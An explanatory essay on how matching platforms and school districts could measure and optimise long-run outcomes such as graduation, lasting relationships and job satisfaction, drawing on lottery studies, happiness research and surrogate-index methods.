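If both children get their first choice, the expected number of college graduates is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. If they swap schools, it is 0.54 + 0.42 = 0.96. An algorithm that maximised the expected number of graduates would therefore assign each child to the school they liked less.

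Theo's parents might agree to the swap if they saw the forecast, since it raises his chances by 12 points. Mina's might refuse if Ash is ten minutes' walk away, Birch is an hour by bus, and they don't think 4 points are worth two hours a day. The algorithm would count both moves as improvements because it has no information about travel time.

The swap raises the total only because the two schools suit the children differently. If Ash raised every child's chances by the same amount, swapping children would change who benefited but not how many graduated. This limits what reassignment could achieve in New York. A child there could gain 0.56 standard deviations by choosing a school for its effectiveness, but 0.36 of that comes from getting into a school that is better for the average pupil, and the city can't put everyone in its best schools. Only the gains from a better fit could go to many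 children at once, and even those might shrink, since a school's effect could change along with its pupils.

Deming simulated a rule for Charlotte that gave school seats to the applicants with the highest predicted risk of crime instead of drawing names at random, and found that it would cut the social cost of crime by a further 27%. He notes that such a rule would be controversial, and illegal if the prediction used race. A child with good behaviour and grades could also lose a seat because their predicted risk was low.

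The district had already taken a milder step by giving low-income applicants priority at schools with few poor pupils. The rule only changed who came first when a school had more applicants than seats, so it didn't send anyone to a school they hadn't asked for. Deming estimates that it lowered crime by 12% compared with a lottery without priorities. His estimate leaves out effects on the classmates who stayed behind, but Bibler and colleagues expect that those classmates would lose less if more of the lottery winners were lower-achieving students.

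One good reason to stop at priorities is that families know things a forecast leaves out. According to the Romanian study's companion column on VoxEU, a school with lower value added may offer a safe environment or a short commute, and parents may willingly accept the trade. A forecast that is right on average can also be badly wrong about one child, and its designers may have picked the wrong outcome. For example, an algorithm that maximised exam scores in Trinidad and Tobago would have overruled parents who were trying to keep their children out of trouble.

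Families can also resist their assignments. Bibler and colleagues found that children who lost Charlotte's school lottery were more likely to move to another neighbourhood. If a district overrode many first choices, the families who could afford to move or pay for a private school would probably do so, and the rest would have to accept the school assigned using the forecast.

The best argument for overruling parents' rankings of schools is that the child lives with the consequences of a list someone else wrote. When parents know little about the schools, respecting their ranking may protect their freedom more than the child's interests. But a district can give parents a model's forecast without imposing it. It could also use its existing lotteries to test whether the winners the model expected to benefit most gained more than the other winners. Until a model has passed that test, it is hard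 to justify using it to overrule parents.

### Sites that sell leads

Commercial websites also help people choose colleges and training courses. Some of them earn money from lead generation, which means collecting people's contact details and selling them to schools looking for students. Suppose a cheap local college would suit someone best but pays nothing for enquiries, while an expensive online course pays $60 for each one. The site earns $60 by recommending the online course, whether or not the student finishes it.

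In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the operators of Gigats, a website that advertised job openings. The FTC alleged that Gigats claimed to be screening applicants for employers, but was really gathering leads and steering job seekers towards schools and training programmes that paid for the leads. The operators settled. The order set a $90.2 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend once they paid $360,000.

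Regulators have also pursued schools that buy leads. In 2019 Career Education Corporation, which ran for-profit universities, agreed to pay $30 million to settle FTC charges over the companies that supplied its leads. The FTC alleged that some of these companies had falsely claimed links with the US military or had collected people's details by pretending to offer help with jobs or benefits.

Unlike a dating app, a lead seller has no reason to keep anyone searching, because it gets paid as soon as someone hands over a phone number. But it does have an incentive, which school districts don't, to recommend whichever school pays the most. Regulators could look for this by comparing what each school pays a site with how often the site recommends it to similar students, and then checking how many of those students graduate.

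## Deciding what counts as a good long-run outcome

A long-run outcome has to be chosen before anyone can measure it. Graduation would be a better goal for a college-search site than selling leads, but a student may want other things from a course too. A platform that optimises for the wrong ten-year outcome can do as much harm as one that optimises for clicks, and its managers may not notice the mistake for ten years.

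### Candidate measures and hard cases

Six measures are obvious candidates. Each is reasonable in ordinary cases and misleading in some harder ones.

| Measure | Where it applies | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Relationships, jobs | A couple stay married for 30 years and are miserable for 25 of them |
| Satisfaction | All three | A man is content only because he has got used to a job far below his abilities |
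| Earnings | Jobs, schooling | A lawyer earns a fortune and wishes she had become a teacher |
| Attainment | Schooling | A school raises its pupils' test scores and lowers their well-being |
| Health | All three | A woman with a chronic illness has a loving marriage |
| The person's own later judgement | All three | Someone who gave up a career for a spouse can't bear to call it a mistake |

Duration is the easiest outcome to measure, since it takes only two dates, but a longer marriage can go with a less satisfying life. Suppose Marta is unhappily married for ten years and rates her life at 5 out of 10 throughout. Ivan has four good years of marriage at 8, a year at 4 while he gets divorced, and five years at 7. Marta's marriage lasted at least twice as long, yet Ivan's average over the decade is 7.1 and hers is 5.

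Some divorces seem to help both sexes. In *Do Divorcing Couples Become Happier By Breaking Up?*, Gardner and Oswald (2005) followed about 430 British people whose marriages ended. They measured mental strain with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, on which healthy people typically score 10 to 13. Average strain was 12.98 two years before the split, 14.85 in the year of the split and 11.98 two years after it, and men and women benefited equally. Many of these marriages were probably in trouble two years before they ended, so the study shows relief from a failing marriage, and the match may still have been a bad one. A platform that judged matches by duration would rate a bad match more highly the longer people took to leave it.

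Earnings are easy to check in official records, but they can't show whether a lawyer regrets taking her job. A job site would have to ask her whether she would take it again. Health matters to nearly everyone, but so many other things affect it that only a very large experiment could detect the effect of a better match. Health is probably more useful as a warning sign, for instance of jobs that injure people.

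Measures of attainment can also conflict with each other. Fabregas (2023), in *Trade-Offs of Attending Better Schools*, compared Mexican pupils who just got into higher-achieving middle schools with pupils who just missed out. Those who got in did modestly better on externally marked tests, but had lower grades and were less likely to graduate on time. They also felt academically inferior to their classmates. Whether a district considered these schools successful would therefore depend on whether it looked at test scores or graduation.

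Satisfaction and later judgement come closer to what people care about, because people weigh everything for themselves. But the two can conflict, as they did in a coin-toss experiment.

### The coin-toss experiment

People who leave a job or a partner differ in many ways from people who stay, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether leaving helped. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem with a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later. About 30% named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

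Nobody had to follow the coin toss, and on important decisions most people probably did what they would have done anyway. Still, those who got heads were more likely to make the change. To find the effect of the change itself, Levitt made the same adjustment as the school-lottery studies, dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who made the change. The table gives the results on a ten-point scale, for people whose decision depended on the coin.

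| Decision | Extra share who made the change after heads | Effect on happiness at two months | Effect on happiness at six months (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting a job | 7 points | +0.9, not significant | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Breaking up | 16 points | +0.6, not significant | +2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| All important decisions | 11 points | +0.6, not significant | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |

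The figure for quitting a job is hard to believe, since it would take someone from 4 to above 9. The coin changed the decisions of only about 7% of people, so the calculation multiplies any chance difference between the groups by about 14. The combined result for important decisions is more trustworthy, though also large.

The participants were unusual. Most came through Freakonomics, Levitt's popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to let a coin settle a major decision. Completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six, because many people dropped out and the experiment ended before everyone was due a second survey. People who had followed the coin seemed somewhat more likely to reply. The most damaging bias would arise if happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, but Levitt found no sign of that for important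 decisions.

The experiment also provides no evidence about people who were sure they wanted to stay. But for people who were undecided, leaving seems to have been the better choice on average. A dating app or job site that judged its matches by how long they lasted would have counted those departures as failures.

Break-ups in general look worse. *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health* reports that life satisfaction fell after couples who lived apart split up. Women recovered within a year, while men remained less satisfied than before. This is compatible with Levitt's finding because the study covers everyone whose relationship ended, including people whose partners left them.

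Levitt also asked people at two months whether they had made the correct decision. Those who made an important change because of the coin were much more likely to think so (by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they weren't yet detectably happier. Less important changes, such as going on a diet, raised this measure by 0.29 but had no detectable effect on happiness at two or six months. Some people may have been justifying what they had already done, or may have valued the change for reasons other than happiness. Either way, a platform that asks former users "Was it the right choice?" can't treat the answer as a measure of their happiness.

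### Getting used to a marriage or a job

Six months is also a short time. People often get used to good and bad events, which psychologists call adaptation. *Reexamining adaptation and the set point model of happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years and found that, on average, they reacted to changes in marital status and then drifted back towards their earlier level of satisfaction. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues) used 20 years of German surveys and could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce or being laid off. The exception was unemployment, to which men hardly adapted.

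Other researchers find that marriage has lasting benefits. Helliwell (2014) found that married people in Britain were more satisfied even after accounting for how satisfied they had been before marrying. Quari (2014), in *Marriage, adaptation and happiness*, reached a similar conclusion with German data and showed that adaptation can appear full or partial in the same sample, depending on the method.

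The answer can depend on the starting point. Suppose Noor rates her life at 7.0 when single, 7.5 in the year before her wedding, 7.7 in the year of the wedding and 7.5 five years later. She has adapted completely if the starting point is the year before the wedding, but she is still half a point better off than when she was single.

The second comparison is the relevant one for a dating app. EL‐Awad, Eves and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles*, studied 1,103 people in Britain and Germany who had been single and living alone and later moved in with a partner. Their life satisfaction peaked in the year they moved in, at about 0.48 standard deviations above its earlier level, and two years later it was still above that level. People who had found their partner a year before moving in had already become more satisfied by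 then. In recent years, marriage brought no detectable further increase. However, the researchers left out couples who separated within those two years, so the result doesn't show what a typical user can expect from a match.

Even if newlyweds on average returned to their earlier level of happiness, the choice of partner could still matter. If half of them ended up a point happier and the other half a point less happy, the average change would be zero, but a service that could tell the two groups apart would be very valuable. Lucas and colleagues found large differences between individuals, though these could reflect people's personalities as well as their marriages.

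New jobs often bring a honeymoon period of high satisfaction that later fades. Zhou (2020), in *When is the grass greener on the other side*, used a survey that followed 10,000 people in Britain for 18 years. Only people who moved up the occupational ladder had a significant honeymoon, while those who moved down were dissatisfied for several years. Chadi and Hetschko (2014) point out that a honeymoon after a voluntary move may arise simply because people switch when they expect something better. A job site that surveyed people only in their third month might therefore measure their satisfaction at its highest, and would need to ask again a year or two later.

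### When use is a poor guide to what people want

A platform that assumes people use whatever is good for them, instead of choosing a measure of good outcomes, can fail its users even if it wants only to help them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

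Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. A user who likes the item on the screen on impulse continues to the next one. The considered preferences reflect the value of each item compared with the other things the user could be doing, but they determine whether the user continues only when the impulsive interest is gone. They also determine whether the user opens the app at all.

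The model is about posts and videos, but it is easy to apply to dating profiles. Suppose a user wants to see ten profiles in an evening. Each is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes is worth 1, so she gains 0.5 per profile. Any profiles she views on impulse after that are worth nothing to her and still cost 1 each. Her net benefit is therefore

*net benefit = 0.5 × profiles she wants to see − 1 × profiles she views on impulse*

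| Version of the app | Profiles she wants to see | Extra profiles on impulse | Profiles viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting profiles | 13 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More compulsive design | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Still more compulsive | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 10 | 6 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

The second and third versions raise use by the same amount, but one helps her and the other harms her, and the company can't tell which is which from the length of her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the version that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit. Making the content any more compulsive causes her to quit, and the company's figures will have improved steadily until she does.

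Maximising use comes close to maximising users' benefit when nothing on a platform is very compulsive and all the content is about equally valuable. To check whether this is so, a company can survey people after their visits and see whether longer visits go with more satisfaction. It can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with how much they do spend. Or it can offer optional breaks. If more people turn them on as use rises, the company is probably raising use at their expense.

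These checks would help a dating app, but they miss most of the benefit of a match. In the model, users benefit from each item as they view it. On a matching platform, they benefit mainly from the partner or job they find, often after they have stopped using the service. How much someone enjoys an evening of swiping may not show whether it will lead to a happy marriage.

### Overruling a user's present choices

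If users' choices can be misleading, a platform might do better to serve the interests it predicts they will have. Suppose Leo tells a dating app that he wants a serious relationship, then spends every evening liking people who say they don't want one. The app could choose his matches based on his likes or his stated goal.

One argument for following the goal is that no ranking is neutral. Following Leo's likes also favors one side of him, usually his impulses. A company may also have seen thousands of people make the same choices and regret them. Levitt's results add some support, since they suggest that people put off changes that would make them happier.

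But a stated goal isn't always the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues treat considered preferences as the real ones, which is sensible for someone who regrets a lost evening, but Leo may have written "serious relationship" because it sounded respectable. Predictions about individuals are also weak. The speed-dating researchers described earlier could not predict at all who would suit whom. And a company that earns money from its recommendations has a reason to conclude that the profitable ones serve its users' true interests.

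People also want different things. In the SSRS poll mentioned earlier, about four in ten people who had used online dating gave a main reason other than finding an exclusive partner. A student looking for summer work doesn't need a job that lasts ten years. EL‐Awad and colleagues found that people became more satisfied when they found a partner, but the analysis included only people who went on to move in with one. It does not show that someone who wants casual dating would gain as much from being steered into a relationship.

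A platform is on the firmest ground when it overrules a user's clicks to serve a goal the user has chosen, explains that it is doing so and lets the user turn this off. If Leo's behaviour keeps contradicting his goal, the app can ask him whether the goal has changed. Overruling the goal itself would take far better predictions than anyone has shown so far. (School districts face a similar question about families' rankings, with the complication that parents are choosing for a child.)

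### When a match changes what a person values

Asking people later whether a match was good for them lets them judge it by their own values, but the match may have changed those values. In Fabregas's study, pupils who got into the higher-achieving schools became more likely to give up plans for an academic education and choose a vocational one. A pupil who wanted to go to university at 12 may be happy to train as an electrician at 16. The school failed her by the goals she had at 12, but did her no harm by those she has at 16.

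One argument for using people's later judgement is that they know more by then and have to live with the result. Someone who never wanted children may become a devoted parent, and it would be odd to call that a failure because of what they believed at 25. But if only the later judgement counted, a platform could succeed by lowering people's hopes, which is a reason to use the earlier one. A job site that sent ambitious people to dull jobs would get good reviews once they had stopped expecting anything better.

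Users' later judgements may also fail to show which of two good options was better. Suppose Priya can join a charity or a bank. After ten years she would care most about the charity's cause if she had worked there, or about money if she had joined the bank, and either way she would be glad she had turned down the other job. Because she would approve of either choice, asking her later can't show which job the site should have recommended.

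The reason people's goals changed can help show how much weight to give the new ones. The Mexican pupils did slightly better on external tests, yet felt less able because their classmates were stronger. If that feeling led them to change their plans, they did so partly because of a misleading comparison, which is a reason to give their earlier hopes more weight. A pupil who tried both kinds of course and preferred the vocational one would deserve more deference. A platform or district could record people's goals at the start, ask about them again later, and investigate any large shift before counting it as a success or a failure.

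### Two people in every match

All of these measures describe one person, but a match has two sides. Gardner and Oswald note that a divorce may not be voluntary for both spouses, and their averages don't show whether both members of the same couple gained. Levitt's results cover the people who tossed the coin but not the partners they left.

Suppose an app can introduce Hana to Luis or to Marek. With Luis, she would rate her life at 9 a few years later and he would rate his at 4. With Marek, both would give a 6. If the app adds up each pair's scores, it will choose Luis (13 against 12), even though he would be unhappy and might well leave. Ranking pairs by their lower score would favor Marek, and seems the better rule for couples because a relationship lasts only as long as both people want it to.

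The rule doesn't apply to jobs, where one side is usually an organisation. When a nurse leaves a clinic for better pay, she gains and the clinic has to fill a vacancy, and there is no common scale for comparing her gain with the clinic's loss. A job site could at least record the two results separately. The clinic probably knows its own hiring costs, but the site would have to make an effort to find out how the nurse is doing.

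## Estimating a ten-year effect from early signs

A job site can learn how a nurse is doing most simply by asking her or, if she agrees, checking official records. Learning whether the site's ranking made any difference to her is harder. The site has to compare people who were randomly shown different rankings, then wait for years. By the time it has a ten-year result, it will have replaced the ranking many times. Statisticians can estimate a late effect from early signs, but their methods still depend on having followed some people for the full period.

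### Following people for years

Surveys can cover almost anything, including satisfaction and regret, but people stop answering them. If 80% of the remaining participants answer each yearly survey, 33% remain after five years and 11% after ten.

People who answer a follow-up survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a dating app surveys 1,000 former users after five years, and 200 of them are still with someone they met on it. If half of those 200 reply but only a quarter of the other 800 do, the measured success rate is 33% instead of 20%. Now suppose a new ranking algorithm annoys the users it doesn't help, and only a fifth of those 800 reply. The measured success rate rises to 38%, even though the number of couples hasn't changed.

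As with exit surveys, a company can reduce this problem by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply, for instance by phoning them or offering payment. It also has to keep contact details for years after people close their accounts, along with answers about their love lives that a hacker or a divorce lawyer might want.

A company can measure what a change did by keeping a held-out group, a random set of users who stay on the old version after everyone else gets the new one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms have tested some single features for longer.

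Longer tests can change the conclusion. A badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those that dealt with clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But participants saw more reversals when a company changed how it judged the quality or relevance of content, which is close to what a matching platform does when it improves its recommendations.

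These companies also mean something different by "long-term". The workshop's standard problem was to predict the number of daily users after six months, and participants found it hard to beat a simple forecast based on early daily user numbers. A dating app can't forecast five-year relationships this way, because it has none to count in the first week.

Keeping a held-out group on the old version means that engineers have to maintain it, and its users miss out if the new version is better. A matching platform can track most people while they use the service but not after they leave, so it still needs surveys or official records to measure the later outcome. The held-out group and the users of the new version can also affect each other when they compete for the same partners or jobs.

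Official records solve much of the drop-out problem, because people appear in them without answering a survey. The Swedish and Danish job experiments described earlier used such records, as did the studies of Charlotte's school lotteries. But marriage registers leave out couples who live together without marrying, and people who move abroad disappear from both marriage and tax records.

The main risk of linking records is to privacy. A match usually requires a name and date of birth or an identity number, and a dating company's files can reveal a person's sexuality. The company could make linking safer by sending a statistics agency only each person's identity and experimental group and having the agency return averages. The agency would still learn who had used the app, so the company should ask for consent when people join. Those who refuse might differ from those who agree.

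### Predicting the late outcome

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate a long-run effect without waiting for it, which none of the methods above allows. A surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict the effect of a change on a later one. The surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome. The method has four steps.

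1. Run an experiment that assigns people at random to the old or the new version, and record their early outcomes.
2. Find a second dataset that contains the same early outcomes and the late one. It can cover people who joined years ago and were never in an experiment.
3. Use the second dataset to build a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from background traits such as age.
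4. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

If S stands for a person's early outcomes, X for their background and Y for the late outcome, then

*index(s, x) = average Y in the second dataset among people with S = s and X = x*

*estimated long-run effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group*

When the model is a weighted sum of early outcomes, you can estimate the ten-year effect by multiplying the effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight and adding the results.

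Suppose a dating app's old records show that 4% of users who had a long conversation (the kind Tinder counts as a Spark) were in a couple five years later with someone they met on the app, compared with 1% of other users. The company then tests a redesign, which raises the share of users who have a long conversation from 20% to 25%.

| Version | Calculation | Predicted share in a five-year couple |
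|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% × 4% + 80% × 1% | 1.60% |
| New | 25% × 4% + 75% × 1% | 1.75% |

The index therefore predicts a gain of 0.15 percentage points, or 15 more people in every 10,000.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain directly, the company would need about 115,000 users in each group and would have to wait five years. If the redesign works as predicted, about 170 of the 115,000 users kept on the old version would miss out on a lasting relationship. Detecting the rise in long conversations would take only about 1,100 users in each group.

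The shortcut depends on three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must be alike at the start, which random assignment ensures. Second, the redesign must affect five-year couples only through the early outcomes, so that two people with the same early outcomes and background have the same prospects whichever version they used. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. Third, people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same prospects in the experiment as in the old records, which they call comparability.

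The later the outcome, the harder it is to defend the assumption that earlier and current users are comparable. A ten-year index needs data on people who joined at least ten years ago, when the app, its users and dating habits may have been different.

### When extra conversations lead nowhere

Suppose the redesign works by suggesting replies, which keeps chats going between people who would otherwise have lost interest. The extra conversations are idle, so they don't make users more likely to find a partner.

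| Users of the new version | Share of users | True chance of a five-year couple | People in couples, per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have had a long conversation anyway | 20% | 4% | 80 |
| Have one only because of the redesign | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Have no long conversation | 75% | 1% | 75 |

The total is 160, exactly the same as under the old version, although the index predicted 175.

The true effect can also be negative. If idle chats take up time that users would have spent on better ones, the chance in the first row might fall from 4% to 3.5%. The total would then be 150, so the redesign would produce more conversations but fewer couples, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Even if the extra conversations were as good as the old ones, a fall from 4% to 3.25% in the first row would cancel the whole predicted gain.

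The mistake comes from the old records, where users who have long conversations may be more sociable, or keener to settle down, and would have found partners more often anyway. A redesign that leads other users to have long conversations doesn't give them those traits, so the estimated long-run effect would be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper, explains that such hidden traits can violate surrogacy even when a change works entirely through the early outcome.

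The economist David McKenzie gives a similar example in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, prompted by his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose some women always work, some never do, and some work only when an employer receives a subsidy for them. In past records, women with jobs at 23 would usually have jobs at 30, because most of them always work. But a subsidy raises early employment only among women who stop working when it ends, so an index based on early employment would wrongly predict a lasting effect.

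Detailed user records don't necessarily produce accurate estimates of long-term effects. In a 21-month experiment, researchers varied the amount of advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, and compared the true long-term effects with estimates from ordinary user data. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when the researchers controlled for many differences between users.

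Adding early outcomes that come closer to the late one can improve the estimate. In the dating example, suppose that half of the users who had a long conversation went on a date, and that 7% of those who did were in a five-year couple, compared with 1% of everyone else. The average for users with long conversations is still 4%. But idle chats lead to no extra dates, so an index based on dates would correctly predict no gain. The index would wrongly predict a gain if the company pushed people into dates they didn't want.

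An index can also underestimate a long-run effect. Suppose the app starts showing more clearly whether people want children. Users might go on as many dates as before, but fewer of their relationships would end over that question. The index would predict no gain because the benefit doesn't come through the number of dates. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), effects that bypass the early measure are common in practice.

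### Six quarters standing in for nine years

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a California job-training programme for people on welfare. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in several counties to the programme or to a control group. Unemployment-insurance records cover the recipients' employment in each of the next 36 quarters. In Riverside County, the programme raised the average share of people in work over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

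Athey and colleagues then estimated this result without using Riverside's later outcomes. From Riverside, they used only the early outcomes of 5,445 people. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full nine years. The table compares their index with a simpler estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

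| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true 6.4 points, while the simpler estimate was almost twice as high. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the effect on employment was large at first but faded. The index accounted for the fading because records from the other counties showed how often early jobs led to later ones. It also predicted that earnings would rise by $239 a quarter, close to the true rise of $249.

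The index was more precise than the nine-year experiment itself, because it left out the ups and downs of later years that had nothing to do with the programme. Athey and colleagues put the reduction in standard errors at 35%, which is like having a sample 2.4 times as large. (Their detailed results show a bigger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6.)

Since they had the full records, they could also test the assumptions. If the early outcomes capture the programme's whole effect, knowing who took part should not improve the prediction. With one quarter of data it did, because participants' employment was 5.2 points higher than predicted from their early records. With six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) tests other estimators on the same programme and finds that they also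 became more accurate as the number of quarters rose from two to twelve.

The comparability assumption did not hold. Over the nine years, employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters. The index probably still worked because a gap that is the same for participants and controls cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. A gap that affected mainly people with early jobs would not have cancelled out, because the programme gave more people early jobs.

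The success depends heavily on the assumptions. The six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without the surrogacy assumption, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without the comparability assumption.

No one at the time would have known that six quarters were enough. After two quarters, the index gave only about half the true effect. Researchers can get some warning of such errors by using the same early data to predict outcomes after two, three and four years, then checking each prediction as the results come in. Athey and colleagues found that the six-quarter index passed this kind of check.

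Long-run effects are also easier to estimate for employment than for dating, because the early data include part of the outcome. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, whereas a dating app's conversation counts don't measure any part of a five-year relationship.

### Tests in other settings

The California result is one success, but *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an accurate prediction in one trial doesn't guarantee accuracy in others. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader test, which compared the index's estimate with the effect eventually found in each of nine long trials from development economics.

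Bernard and colleagues found that the index, which is based on early measures, underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. An error of that size would halve the estimate for a programme with a true effect of 0.10. The researchers suggest that the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. But the index's standard errors were about half as large as those from the long-term results.

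They also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the model predicted late outcomes more accurately in the second dataset. A model can accurately predict who will find a partner and still be wrong about the effect of a redesign. Companies with a lot of data may overlook this and trust an index because it forecasts individual users well. The evidence on whether the bias grows with the length of the wait was inconclusive.

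Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That makes sense for a programme that gives poor families several kinds of help, but it would be risky for a dating app. If a company redesigns the app to produce more long conversations, the index is more likely to be too high.

Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, explain when the index underestimates or overestimates a long-run effect. The estimate is too low if people who received the treatment tend to do better later than others with the same early outcomes and background, as when clearer information about children makes relationships last. It is too high if they tend to do worse, as when the treatment leads to idle conversations.

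Researchers usually can't observe this remaining link, so Fan and colleagues calculate how the estimated effect would change if the link were weaker or stronger. They express its strength as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when surrogacy holds. A tau of 0.032 indicates a very weak link. Between height and weight, for example, it would mean that the taller person was also the heavier one in 51.6% of pairs.

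They applied the method to a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to randomly chosen poor households. The data covered 854 households. The early outcomes, measured two years after the programme, included consumption, food security and borrowing. The late outcome was the value of the household's assets a year later.

If surrogacy held exactly, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Once tau rose above about 0.032, the estimate became positive and statistically significant. With no limit on the remaining link, the effect could range from a loss of $132 to a gain of $149, even though the early and late outcomes were only one year apart. These extremes require a perfect link, so they don't show that every index is useless. But a company that reports a single estimate should also report how small a departure from surrogacy would change its decision.

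Researchers are trying to relax the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for example, develops a version of the surrogate index for cases where hidden traits affect both the early and the late outcomes. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in real experiments. If an index based on six quarters of data worked for many training programmes, researchers could use it for a new one with more confidence.

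### What a platform would need to collect

To estimate long-run effects, a platform needs early outcomes that come close to what users want, and late outcomes for some past users, including those who left discouraged. It must also keep a record of which version each person saw, even after they close their account.

| | Dating app | Job site | School district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early outcomes | Whether people met, met again and were a couple after six months | Hire, pay, hours and whether the person is still in the job after six quarters | Attendance, grades and pupils' survey answers in the first year |
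| Late outcomes | Whether the couple are still together and how satisfied each partner is | Employment and earnings from official records; satisfaction from surveys | College, employment and arrests from official records |
| Source of fair comparisons | Random tests of rankings | Random tests across people and whole cities | Admission lotteries |
| Main difficulty | Reaching former users | Getting consent to link records | Following pupils who move away |

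School districts have a head start because many have run lotteries for years. A district that kept its lists of winners and losers could link them to college records now and check which first-year measures would have predicted the results.

A dating app would have to start with surveys. It would need about 6,000 replies from each kind of user to estimate the 4% in the earlier example to within half a percentage point and the 1% to within a quarter of a point. If a third of people still answer after five years, it would need to enrol about 36,000 in total. A large app could enrol that many, and could use the first year's replies to test whether early signs such as a second date predict which couples are still together after twelve months.

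Only experiments can show whether an index of early signs correctly predicts the long-run effects of a redesign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this. They also warn that an index may work only for changes like those it was tested on, so one that works for changes to notifications may not work for changes to rankings.

A company that has run many long experiments can learn the index from them. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes comparing the average early and late effects across past experiments, which requires weaker assumptions than learning from individual users. But the company needs at least as many experiments as early measures, and usually far more.

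Chance can mislead this method too. If one group happens to contain more sociable people, it will have more conversations and more couples, even if the redesign did nothing. Across many small experiments, these chance differences make conversations look like a cause of couples. Companies can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in two and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

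Companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very good or very bad, so their long experiments are mostly ones with modest effects. An index learned from these experiments may be unreliable for a major redesign. A dating app could reduce this bias by randomly choosing some of its ranking tests at the outset and following everyone in them for five years, regardless of the first month's results.

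## Training a matching system on outcomes that arrive late

A company can use an index of long-run success to judge redesigns, or it can train its ranking algorithm to maximise the index. Training is riskier, because the algorithm will favour introductions that the index overrates as well as those that are really good.

### How an accurate index can mislead a ranking

Suppose a dating app's records show that 4% of long conversations lead to a couple who are still together five years later. The app introduces some pairs who live near each other and others who live far apart. Nearby pairs have a long conversation 25% of the time, and 5% of those conversations lead to a lasting couple. Distant pairs have a long conversation 50% of the time, because chatting is easier than meeting, but only 2% of those conversations lead to a lasting couple. Assume that no couple forms without a long conversation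 and that the index ignores distance.

| Per 1,000 introductions | Old ranking | Ranking trained on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby pairs | 800 | 0 |
| Distant pairs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Long conversations | 300 | 500 |
| Lasting couples predicted by the index | 12 | 20 |
| Actual lasting couples | 12 | 10 |

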